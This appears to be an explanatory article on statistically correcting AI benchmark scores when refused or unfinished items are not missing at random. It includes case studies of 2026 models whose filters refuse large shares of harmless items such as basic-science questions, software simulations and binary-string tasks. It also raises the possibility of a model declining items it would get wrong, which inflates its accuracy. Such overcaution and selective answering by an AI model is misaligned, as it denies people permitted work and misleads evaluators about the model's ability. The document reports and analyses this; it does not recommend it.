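# Correcting AI benchmark scores when refused or unfinished items are not missing at random

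## Benchmark scores, missing answers and latent ability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that an evaluator gives to AI models and marks. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. This works well when every item has an answer, but often some do not because the model refuses, a safety filter blocks the request, a server fails, a time limit expires, or the model abandons the task halfway. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the missing answers, and that decision can change the score by many points. Statisticians call this problem missing data and know it mostly from surveys and clinical trials. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, know it from examinees who skip questions. Methods for correcting benchmark scores borrow from both fields.

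### The table of answers

Benchmark results form a table with one row per AI model and one column per item. The entry Y_ij is 1 if model i's answer to item j is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such tables can be large. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, analysed 2,211 models from a public leaderboard, on benchmarks of up to 12,032 items.

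A second table of the same shape holds the missingness indicator, R_ij, which, despite its name, is 1 when the evaluator observed an answer and 0 when not. Where R is 0, Y is the mark the model would have received had it answered.

Here is one model's row on a ten-item benchmark, invented for illustration:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
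| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a model gets five of ten benchmark items right and two wrong, and the other three answers are missing. Raw accuracy divides the right answers by all items, so it counts missing answers as wrong and gives 5/10, or 50%. Conditional accuracy divides by the answered items only, which gives 5/7, or 71%. As estimates of what the model would have scored on all ten items, both rely on assumptions about the missing three. Raw accuracy is correct if the model would have got all three wrong, while conditional accuracy is correct if it would have done as well on them as on the other seven, getting about 2.1 of the three right.

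Psychometricians distrust both scoring omitted items as wrong and dropping them. Lord (1973), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses*, said that analysts estimating ability cannot properly treat omitted items as wrong. *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses* states that dropping them overestimates ability when the omissions partly reflect a lack of it, and that no fixed scoring rule is a sound solution.

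Some AI evaluators check how much their handling of missing answers affects the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values rather than ability, excludes refusals and unreadable outputs, then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common response to that item. This is a useful test of one alternative assumption, but it would not detect a model that refuses exactly those items on which its answer would have been unusual.

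### Three kinds of missingness

Which guess is reasonable depends on why the answers are missing. The standard classification goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. However, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin never mentioned "missing completely at random" in that paper and worked with a related condition, "observed at random". Later authors settled on three terms, and the name of the middle one, "missing at random", is misleading.

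Answers are **missing completely at random** when the probability that an answer is missing does not depend on any answer, observed or missing, or on any other recorded data. For example, a server that crashes at random times produces such gaps. The remaining answers are then a random sample of all the answers, so conditional accuracy is unbiased but less precise than accuracy on a full run.

Answers are **missing at random** when the chance of a gap may depend on what the evaluator has observed but, given that, does not depend on what the missing answer would have been. In symbols, with Y_obs for the observed marks, Y_mis for the missing ones and X for recorded facts such as an item's topic:

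P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, X) = P(R | Y_obs, X)

Suppose a benchmark has 50 biology items and 50 history items, and a model would get 40% of the biology and 80% of the history right, for 60% overall. A filter, which uses only each item's recorded topic, blocks a random half of the biology items. Of the 75 remaining answers, 10 in biology and 40 in history are right, so conditional accuracy is 67%. Because the topic is recorded, the evaluator can easily correct this bias by computing accuracy within each topic and averaging the two, which gives 60%. If the filter had blocked all the biology items, missingness would still depend only on topic, but there would be no biology answers from this model, and any estimate of its overall accuracy would require assumptions connecting the two subjects.

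(Usage varies here. Some authors classify gaps that depend only on fully recorded facts like topic as a "covariate-dependent" form of missing completely at random. The repair is the same under either name.)

Answers are **missing not at random** (also called informative missingness) when, even after accounting for all observed data, the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself or on some unobserved trait. For example, a model may decline the items it would get wrong. The more of those items it declines, the closer its conditional accuracy, measured only on the items it answers, gets to 100%, whatever its ability. The items' recorded topics don't account for these gaps.

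Refusals can belong to different missing-data classes, depending on the process that causes them. In their simulations, Qu and colleagues group safety refusals with network delays and rate limits as missing completely at random, reasoning that such failures come from outside the model. A few paragraphs later, they give items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random, which they simulate by deleting every wrong answer to a random selection of items. Both classifications could be correct, for different refusals.

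### When an analyst can ignore the gaps

Rubin asked when an analyst may leave the process that caused the missing data out of the calculation. The answer uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the collected data as a function of the unknown quantities. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of those unknowns that makes this probability largest.

When answers are missing, the collected data consist of the observed marks and the pattern of gaps. Their joint probability adds up every way in which the missing marks could have turned out:

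L(ω, φ) = Σ f(Y_obs, Y_mis; ω) × g(R | Y_obs, Y_mis; φ)

Here f is the probability of the marks, with unknown parameters ω, while g is the probability of the gap pattern given the marks, with unknown parameters φ. The sum runs over all possible values of Y_mis. If the answers are missing at random, g has the same value for all of them, so it comes out in front:

L(ω, φ) = g(R | Y_obs; φ) × Σ f(Y_obs, Y_mis; ω)

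The remaining sum is the probability of the observed marks. It is the only part that contains ω, so an analyst who drops g gets the same estimate of ω, and the missingness is then ignorable. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* states this factorisation as a theorem. The theorem also requires, as Rubin did, that the parameters be distinct, meaning that the value of φ does not restrict the value of ω.

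In the ten-item example, suppose all the items are equally hard and the model has probability p of answering each one correctly.

- If a server loses each answer with probability φ, the likelihood is p⁵(1−p)² × φ³(1−φ)⁷. It is largest at p = 5/7, which is conditional accuracy.
- If the model instead answers everything it would get right, and declines each item it would get wrong with probability φ, then every gap conceals a wrong answer. The likelihood becomes p⁵(1−p)⁵ × φ³(1−φ)², which is largest at p = 1/2. That is raw accuracy.

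So each of the two familiar scores is the best estimate under its own account of why answers are missing. If the account behind the 50% score is correct, an evaluator who ignores the declined items would wrongly report 71%. Both accounts can exactly reproduce the observed 50% right, 20% wrong and 30% missing, so even a thousand more items in the same proportions would not show which is correct.

"Ignorable" describes the model of why answers are missing, not the missing answers themselves. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take it as permission to forget that data are missing at all. In the biology and history example, the gaps are ignorable for an analysis that includes topic, yet conditional accuracy is still seven points too high. Confidence intervals require stronger assumptions than a single estimate because they describe what would happen over repeated runs. Ibrahim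 and Molenberghs (2009), in *Missing Data Methods in Longitudinal Studies*, write that such inference generally requires answers to be missing completely at random. Seaman and colleagues distinguish an intermediate condition, "everywhere" missing at random, under which the missing-at-random property holds for every pattern of gaps that could have arisen, not just the one that did. This condition is sufficient for intervals built from the likelihood.

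### Item response models

Equal difficulty was a convenience. Real items differ, and if the missing ones are mostly the hard ones, a count of right answers misleads. Item response theory, the standard framework behind large school assessments such as PISA, gives each item its own parameters and each respondent an ability. The two-parameter model is

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The left side is the probability of a right answer, and exp is the exponential function. Each AI model has a single ability value, θ (theta), which nobody observes directly. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a model with θ = b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. The older, simpler Rasch model sets a to 1 for every item.

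For an item with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a model with θ = 1 has a(θ − b) = 0.75. Since exp(−0.75) is about 0.47, the model's chance of a right answer is 1/1.47, or 68%. A weaker model with θ = −0.5 has an 18% chance on the same item. With a = 1, the two chances would be 62% and 27%, so the item would separate the models less well.

Notation differs between authors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write d + aθ where the formula above has a(θ − b), so their d equals −ab. Qu and colleagues add b instead of subtracting it, so their b measures easiness. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually fix it by giving θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across respondents.

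The theory also assumes local independence, which means that, given θ, getting one item right does not change the probability of getting another right. The probability of a whole row is then the product of the probabilities of its entries, and an unanswered item can be left out of the product. Chen and colleagues note that this makes it possible to estimate a respondent's ability from a subset of the items once the item parameters are known. Suppose two models each answer seven items and get five right, one on items of difficulty −1 and the other on items of difficulty 1. Both have a conditional accuracy of 71%, but their Rasch estimates of θ are about −0.1 and 1.9, respectively.

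Estimating latent ability corrects for which items a model answered. But dropping an unanswered item from the likelihood product still ignores why the answer is missing, so the estimate depends on all the conditions in the previous section. *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* applied Rubin's concepts to this problem in item response theory, treating adaptive tests, time limits and omitted answers separately.

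### Ability as a random effect

A random effect is an unobserved value, one for each unit of study, that shifts all of that unit's results together and that the analyst treats as a draw from a population. In a clinical trial with repeated measurements, for example, some patients have high readings at every visit and others have low ones. The analyst assumes that the patients' levels follow a distribution such as a bell curve, rather than treating each level as a separate unknown. The analyst then estimates the curve's width and uses it to estimate a likely level for each patient.

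Ability fits this description because it has one value per AI model, cannot be observed directly, and raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. The match is exact for the Rasch model. *Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models* (2023) notes that a Rasch model with a distribution for ability is the same as a multilevel logistic regression with a random intercept for each student. In a benchmark, AI models take the place of students.

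The alternative is to treat each θ as a fixed unknown, as Rasch originally did. Chen and colleagues describe both views and adopt the population view as probably the more widely accepted. The population view has a practical advantage when a model answers few items. If a model answers only three items and gets all three right, its fixed-parameter estimate is infinite, because a higher θ always fits better. With a population distribution, the estimate is finite and somewhat above average, with a wide margin of error.

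The method assumes that abilities are independent draws from a population, which is less plausible for AI models than for schoolchildren because many models are modified copies of one another. The number of models is often small too. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of distinct models can give much less precise estimates of item parameters than large human samples do, and cites simulation evidence that estimation is harder still when abilities do not follow a bell curve.

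A model that treats ability as a random effect can treat the tendency to answer as a second one. Bacci, Bartolucci and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of student proficiency through a multidimensional finite mixture IRT model*, studied 861 first-year students in Florence who could postpone exams. About 94% sat Accounting and 48% sat Law. Pass rates among those who sat the exams were similar, at 57.5% and 52.9%, but 53.8% of all students passed Accounting and 25.6% passed Law. The researchers expected stronger students to attempt more exams, so they fitted two latent variables, ability and a preference for taking exams, and let ability affect both the attempt and the result. They treated exams a student was never due to take separately from exams the student postponed, because the first kind of gap comes from the timetable and is not evidence about ability.

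The counterpart for an AI model is its response propensity, ξ (xi), an unobserved tendency to produce an answer at all, again with one value per model. If ξ is unrelated to θ, and nothing else connects the gaps to the missing answers, the gaps are ignorable. If weaker models tend to leave more items unanswered, a row with many zeros in R is evidence of low ability, even when no single gap depends on the missing answer. The answers are then missing not at random, because θ is unobserved, and an analysis of Y alone discards that evidence. A joint model uses the evidence by fitting Y and R together and estimating the correlation between θ and ξ.

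## Finding out why each answer is missing

The missingness indicator R is 0 whether the model refused, the server failed or the time limit expired. These causes have different implications for the missing answers, so an evaluator who wants to correct a score first needs to record the cause of each 0. The run logs usually contain enough information to do this.

### Sorting gaps from the logs

Evaluators usually reach commercial models through an API, an interface that returns each response with some data about it. The most useful part is the stop reason, a code for why the output ended: the model finished, for example, or it used up its output allowance, or a safety filter stepped in. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, saved the stop reason of every call before scoring, along with the raw text, the token counts, any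 error message and the name of the model that the API reported. With such a log, an evaluator can mostly tell six causes apart:

| Cause | Trace in the log | What it can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | Normal stop reason; the text declines the task | Topic and provider; also ability, if the model declines what it cannot do |
| Block before the model saw the item | Refusal stop reason; empty text | Topic and wording of the item; the provider's filter |
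| Block of a finished answer | Refusal stop reason; part or all of an answer in the text | Topic and provider; also what the answer contains, and so perhaps whether it is right |
| Transport error | Error message or dropped connection | Provider and network; also difficulty, if long responses fail more often |
| Unparseable output | Normal stop reason; the scoring program finds no answer in the text | Ability to follow instructions; the scoring program |
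| Limit reached | Stop reason for length, or a timeout | Ability and difficulty, since hard items take longer |

The evaluator needs to separate the two kinds of block because a filter that reads only the prompt cannot react to the answer. Such a filter may well block hard items more often than easy ones, but the evaluator has the prompts and can check for that. A filter that reads the output is more troublesome. For example, if the right answer to a toxicology question names a dangerous compound and the wrong answers name harmless ones, the filter removes right answers and lets wrong ones through, so the blocked answers are missing not at random.

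Okonkwo and colleagues found signs of both kinds in one run of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Of its 305 refused responses on MedXpertQA Text, a set of specialist medical exam questions, 266 had no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. An empty response suggests that the filter acted before the model wrote anything, though a provider could also discard what a model has written. Changing the prompt while keeping the answer fixed gives better evidence. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, a later version, refused 44% of requests that showed forty digits with spaces between them and none that showed the same digits without spaces. The correct answers were the same, so the prompt probably triggered the refusals.

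When a model writes a refusal itself, the stop reason is normal, so the evaluator has to find the refusal in the text. Okonkwo and colleagues searched for a fixed set of refusal phrases. In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) counted a refusal only when the stop reason showed a content filter, so they scored refusals in ordinary prose as wrong answers. This affects the results on items that called for JSON, a structured data format, where a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's answers and about a quarter of GPT-6 Sol's were not valid JSON. Most of these were either refusals in prose or JSON inside extra formatting.

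Phrase matching works well for blunt refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase matcher with a panel of three AI judges on 150 responses. The two methods agreed on 146, and the other four were hedged refusals that the matcher missed.

Many responses fall between refusing and answering. In the full *RefusalBench* results, 30.2% of responses were direct or indirect refusals, and another 15.8% attempted the task but left out substantive parts, with explicit caveats. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write fallacious arguments, classifies responses that comply but add substantive disclaimers as "soft refusals". These in-between responses usually contain something to mark, so R is 1, but the evaluator should set the rule for coding them before seeing any scores. Weidener and colleagues also coded the reason for each refusal, which separates claims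 of being unable to do a task from citations of a safety policy. Only a claim of inability is direct evidence about ability, though the claim may be false.

Even transport errors, which seem the safest gaps to ignore, may depend on an item's difficulty. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides logic puzzles in bundles of invented documents, at six levels of difficulty, and counts filtered, transport and invalid outputs separately. GPT-6 Astra had 50 transport failures in 600 attempts, and they spiked at the hardest level. Harder puzzles come with more material and probably take longer to answer, which leaves more time for a connection to fail. An evaluator should therefore tabulate transport errors by difficulty before treating them as random.

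Some empty replies come from the way a provider serves a model. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through a commercial API and on their own computers, with identical weights and prompts. The API returned nothing on 52% of the paired calls, while the local copy always answered. Even when both copies answered, their accuracy differed, at 50% for the API copy and 24% for the local one.

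Running out of output tokens is rarer in these studies but closely tied to difficulty. Saban and colleagues had 90 missing answers among 32,640 attempts, not counting refusals. In 86 of them, the model used all 65,536 tokens it was allowed without producing a visible answer. All but one of the 90 were on long, synthetic items of the type that models fail most often.

Two other cases are easy to overlook because nothing in the answer column looks wrong. The first is a fallback, in which a second model answers an item that the tested model's safeguards blocked, so the log shows an answer that the tested model did not write. Anthropic's release documentation describes Fable 5 as falling back to Claude Opus 4.8, so Okonkwo and colleagues checked the reported model name on all 1,945 refused items. It was Fable 5 every time, so no fallback had taken place. Ozelim and Zenil did get fallback answers,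 by using an API option that enables them. The second case is an item that the evaluator never sent. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, mentions tasks "not invoked under the refusal-stop protocol". The evaluator's own rule causes these gaps.

### Topic, wording and provider

Most of the large gaps reported in 2026 are refusals by Anthropic's models, and several studies recorded enough to show which items they affect.

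Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks, calling each model once per item and scoring answers against fixed keys. On the text benchmarks, the other three models refused at most 0.4% of items. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), 20.0% of PubMedQA, 12.4% of MedXpertQA Text and 99.4% of RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms). Its highest refusal rate on the image benchmarks was 41.5%, for questions about tissue slides.

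Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, accounts for 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. The image version of MedXpertQA, which has its own category labels, shows the same tendency, with "Basic Science" making up 62.5% of refusals and 13.6% of the baseline. Since both benchmarks label their items, an evaluator can compare results within each category, as in the earlier biology and history example.

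Refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations and found that disease type had the strongest association with refusal. They report refusal rates from 48.8%, in a subset where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases, to 99.7%, in a subset made up largely of inherited metabolic disorders. They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but they can't come from it, because only seven of 1,122 cases were not refused under that prompt. The four subsets add up to 1,115 cases and, at the reported rates, 1,011 refusals, which match the totals from a re-run of the refused cases with a reworded prompt. The rates therefore measure how often cases were still refused after the rewording. The original run has only seven cases to compare the refusals with.

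Saban and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,632 items. Each item shows a record of actions in a software environment, such as a file system or a text game, and asks for the environment's response to one more action. Four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 refusals. The API gave a reason for each, and in 99.4% of cases it was a restriction on "violative cyber content", though the items were ordinary simulations. Refusal rates differed by domain and, for two of the models, by how far back in the conversation the deciding event lay:

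| Model | Refused, all items | Code items | Games items | Deciding event within 40 turns | Beyond 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | – | – | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | – | – | 40.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 56% | 16% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 71% | 3% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

The last two columns matter for estimating ability because items beyond 40 turns are much harder. Across all 20 models, success falls from 42.3% to 11.4% on these items, counting refusals as failures. Opus 5 and Fable 5 refused a larger share of them, so the items they answered were easier than the benchmark as a whole, which raises their conditional accuracy. Fable 5.1 refused equally often on both sides of 40 turns, so distance doesn't bias its accuracy in this way, although topic may.

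*EnigmaForge* separates wording from difficulty. Eisner presents the same puzzles as documents with the question stated, as documents with no question, and in formal notation. Claude Opus 5 had 176 filtered responses, covering all 120 formal presentations but only 56 of the 480 in prose (12%). Formal notation can't have made the puzzles more dangerous, so the filter was reacting to their appearance. Fable 5.1 had 585 of its 600 attempts blocked, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. On the 14 records that got through, several of them among the hardest in the set, Fable 5.1 recovered the hidden facts with scores between 0.91 and 1.00. Fourteen answers that a filter let through are a weak basis for estimating ability, but they make it unlikely that lack of skill explains the 585 blocked attempts.

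The benchmark of Ozelim and Zenil, called F-ICL, contains nothing that resembles a sensitive topic. The model sees strings of zeros and ones, each paired with the output of a hidden program, and predicts the output for a new string. There are 120 tasks, each posed nine times with between zero and eight examples. The two researchers sent identical prompts to three configurations:

| Configuration | Queries without an answer | Accuracy with eight examples, gaps counted as wrong |
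|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 16% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 1 of 1,080 | 74% |
| Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% |

Without the fallback, Fable 5 correctly solved 99% of the eight-example tasks it answered. A single accuracy figure would mix its missing answers, which come from the cyber filter, with Opus 4.8's errors, which come from weaker reasoning. Some answers were still missing with the fallback, mostly because the second model's safeguards refused those queries too.

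Refusals by Fable 5 alone also varied with the number of examples, peaking at 35 of the 120 tasks with four examples and falling to 12 with eight. Ozelim and Zenil associate the peak with ambiguous evidence, but their exact solver is already right 98% of the time with four examples, so the evidence is hardly ambiguous by that standard. The layout of the prompt may matter as much as ambiguity.

Provider differences are clearest in *RefusalBench*, because it controls for the task. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within each set, only the target protein changes: the first is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the third comes from a regulated toxin or similar agent. In May 2026, they ran 19 models five times on each prompt. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

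After adjustment for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 if the analysis treats only responses to the same prompt as related, and 5.7 to 77.6 if it treats responses from the same model as related. The wider interval is the better guide because the comparison rests on four models from one company. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to a filter or fixed template in the company's service rather than to case-by-case judgement by the models.

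Provider is only part of the explanation. The highest refusal rate belongs to a model from Moonshot AI, and rates no longer cluster by company once Anthropic is excluded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% of the time and its GPT-5.4 Mini 20.7%. Refusals also change between versions. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, 21 of them about harmless human proteins, and none changed in the other direction. An evaluator should therefore record the exact model version and run date as well as the company.

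The models also refuse different prompts. DeepSeek R1 rarely refused, but its refusals were concentrated in scripting tasks, and its refusal pattern across prompts was negatively correlated with that of every Anthropic model. A single response propensity for each model can represent how often it leaves prompts unanswered but not which ones.

### Testing whether the gaps are informative

An evaluator can check whether refusals are related to difficulty by comparing other models' scores on the items the tested model refused and the items it answered. The tested model's own scores can't be used because they are missing for the refused items. The comparison models should seldom refuse, or at least not refuse the same items, because otherwise the difficulty of those items is still unknown. This can limit which models are suitable for comparison. In *DeflectBench*, refusal rates across prompts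 correlated at 0.68 between the Claude and GPT models, and the correlation for every other pair was below 0.13 in absolute value.

To judge whether refused items were unusually hard, we need to compare other models' results on those items with their results on the rest of the benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues report that all three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA items that Fable 5 missed, counting refusals as misses, and they conclude that the refused items were not uniformly hard. But each of those models got 94% to 96% of MedQA right, so all three must have been right on at least 85% of the whole benchmark. Since 222 of the 258 misses were refusals, all three were right on between 179 and 215 of the refused items, or 81% to 97% of them. By this measure, the refused items were about as easy as the rest, but the comparison could hardly have shown anything else on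 a benchmark where other models get nearly everything right.

The F-ICL results allow a sharper test, which Ozelim and Zenil do not carry out. With eight examples, the filter blocked 12 of the 120 tasks for Fable 5. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 110 of the 120 right, including 95% of the 108 that Fable 5 answered, or 103, so it got 7 of the 12 blocked tasks right. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 gives 98 of 108 and 5 of 12. The blocked tasks were much harder for both models, although the size of the difference is uncertain because there are only 12 of them and the tasks come in mirrored pairs. Fable 5's 99% on answered tasks therefore evidently comes from an easier subset. Fable 5 still leads the other two models on that subset, as Ozelim and Zenil note, but 99% is probably too high an estimate for the full set.

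*DISCERN* reports the most careful version of this comparison. Fable 5 answered 108 of 181 data-preparation and analysis tasks. Eight other models attempted all of them, each earning a score s between 0 and 3 per task. Huang and colleagues define the difficulty of a task as

d = 1 − (sum of the eight scores) / 24

so a task that every model solves perfectly has d = 0. Mean difficulty was 0.309 for the refused tasks and 0.262 for the answered ones. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups, gave p = 0.47: if the two groups had the same distribution of difficulty, a difference at least this large would turn up about half the time. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that this does not establish missingness at random.

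One reason is that a test can miss a real difference. If the difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the difference in means would run from about −0.04 to 0.14. The upper end is half the average task difficulty. This interval treats the tasks as independent, but tasks that share a dataset provide less information than the same number of separate ones, so the true uncertainty is larger.

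Averages can also hide a pattern. Huang and colleagues divided the tasks into five groups, from easiest to hardest, and found refusal rates of 48.6%, 27.8%, 33.3%, 41.7% and 50.0%. Fable 5 refused the easiest and hardest tasks most often, and these two excesses partly cancel in a comparison of means.

More fundamentally, d measures how hard a task is for other models, whereas missing at random is a condition on the marks Fable 5 itself would have received. Suppose the other models get 70% on both the refused and the answered tasks. Fable 5 might have got 90% of the refused tasks right, or only 30% because of a weakness the others do not share. The recorded data would be the same in either case, so no test of that data could tell the two cases apart.

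A significant result would also not have shown whether the answers were missing at random. The other models' scores are part of the observed data, so answers whose absence depends only on those scores are still missing at random. A difference in difficulty, like the one in F-ICL, is evidence that answers are not missing completely at random, and it gives the evaluator a variable to adjust for. But it cannot show whether the gaps still depend on the unseen answers after that adjustment.

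An evaluator also tabulates refusal rates by topic, format and length, and then compares the difficulty of refused and answered items again within each category, because a difference between categories can hide a difference within them or be mistaken for one. In *DISCERN*, refusals depended far more on category than on difficulty. Fable 5 refused all ten preparation tasks on protein data, which were easy for the other models (d below 0.15), and answered all four tasks on linking predicted gene activity to disease, which were hard (d about 0.67). The refused tasks were harder overall, but in the four scientific fields that had both refused and answered tasks, they were slightly easier than the answered ones, by 0.04 after adjusting for each field's average difficulty.

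The tasks fall into 32 families of related analyses. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 families, answered every task in 16, and did some of each in only four. Some of this clustering may come from the stopping rule, if it skipped the rest of a family after a refusal. Whatever the cause, refused and answered tasks can't be compared within 28 of the families, and a regression of refusal on field and task level failed to converge for a similar reason. Fable 5 has no marks in the 12 refused families, so any estimate of its accuracy there has to come from its results on other kinds of task.

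## Deciding what the score should measure

An evaluator who knows why answers are missing still has to decide exactly what the score is supposed to estimate, called its target quantity, before correcting it. A correction moves the score towards the true value of that quantity, and a benchmark with refusals has several possible targets. Depending on which one the evaluator chooses, the same refusal can be a failure, a missing value or neither.

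### Four target quantities

The choice of what to measure can change the score substantially. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a company that benchmarks commercial models, reports a run in which Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable 5.1 refused. With this fallback, the score on SRE Bench was 22.90%, or 60 of 262 tasks. The fallback was involved in 195 tasks, and counting all of those as failures lowers the score to 10.69%, or 28 tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, and the runs with fallback solved 32 of 195.

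In the table below, Y and R are the tested model's marks and missingness indicators, as before. N is the number of items, and Z is the mark given to the fallback's answer.

| Target quantity | Formula | A refusal is | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the product as served, with no fallback | Σ RY / N | A failure | 28/262 = 10.7% |
| Success of the product with fallback | Σ [RY + (1 − R)Z] / N | A handover, and a failure only if the second model fails | 60/262 = 22.9% |
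| Accuracy had every item been answered | Σ Y / N | A missing value | Unknown |
| Accuracy on answered items | Σ RY / Σ R | Outside the score | 28/67 = 41.8% |

The first row is raw accuracy and the last is conditional accuracy. We introduced both earlier as rival guesses at what a model would have scored on all the items, but each is also an exact measure of something else. Only the third target includes item scores that nobody observed, so only it needs a missing-data method to deal with refusals.

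Each target serves a different decision. A developer who plans to call the model through its API with no fallback needs the first, because a refused request leaves the developer's customer without an answer. Someone who uses an app that switches models automatically needs the second. The third is for people who want to know about the model itself, such as researchers tracking progress or a safety team asking what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its filter. The fourth suits users who notice a refusal at once, can do the task some other way, and want to know how far to trust the answers they do get.

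That last use works only if the user's own tasks resemble the answered items. Fable 5 refused nearly everything on RareBench, the rare-disease benchmark, and gave only six answers fit to score. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reports that the model's first-ranked diagnosis was right in 4 of 1,122 cases, or 0.36%. Those four are 67% of the six scorable answers. The other three models in the study got between 20.9% and 27.7%. The 0.36% correctly describes a product that is useless for this task. But neither figure is a reasonable estimate of how well Fable 5 can diagnose rare diseases, because the 0.36% mostly reflects refusals and the 67% rests on six unusual cases.

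Conditional accuracy also makes experiments harder to interpret. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether AI models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. One judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, and another declined none of the same items. Because rewording can also change which items a judge answers, a difference in accuracy between two wordings may come from the selection of items.

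The choice of target also affects how to treat gaps other than refusals. Under the first target, a crash of the provider's server counts as a failure of the product, because a customer would have got no answer either. If the evaluator's own network drops the connection, the answer is a missing value even under that target, because the product didn't cause the problem. The evaluator therefore has to decide separately for each cause in the log whether it counts as a failure or a missing value under the chosen target.

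### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

At launch, Fable 5's safety filters, called classifiers, screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some AI research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead in Anthropic's own apps. Flagged requests sent through the API were refused unless the evaluator had enabled this fallback. Evaluators therefore had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or together with the fallback, and they made different choices.

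Vals AI published scores for Claude Fable 5 calculated in two ways. The model often refused questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names four benchmarks that this mainly affected, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th.

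The difference of 37.62 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, since it got 55.56% right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, so its 94th place is almost entirely due to refusals. On the Vals Index, the company's overall score, the choice of target hardly mattered, since the score was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. A buyer who looked only at the index would not learn that the product was unreliable for science questions.

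Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 with the fallback before launch and published one blended score. The combination scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, which was the highest score at the time. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. The blended score is a clear measure of the second target, and the company named the fallback model alongside it. But readers can't work out Fable 5's own score from the blend.

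A third approach came from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, with the switch to Opus 4.8 often coming partway through. The evaluators separated "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 did alone, from the rest:

| Model | Untouched tasks | Tasks with fallback | Composite |
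|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | – | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | – | – |

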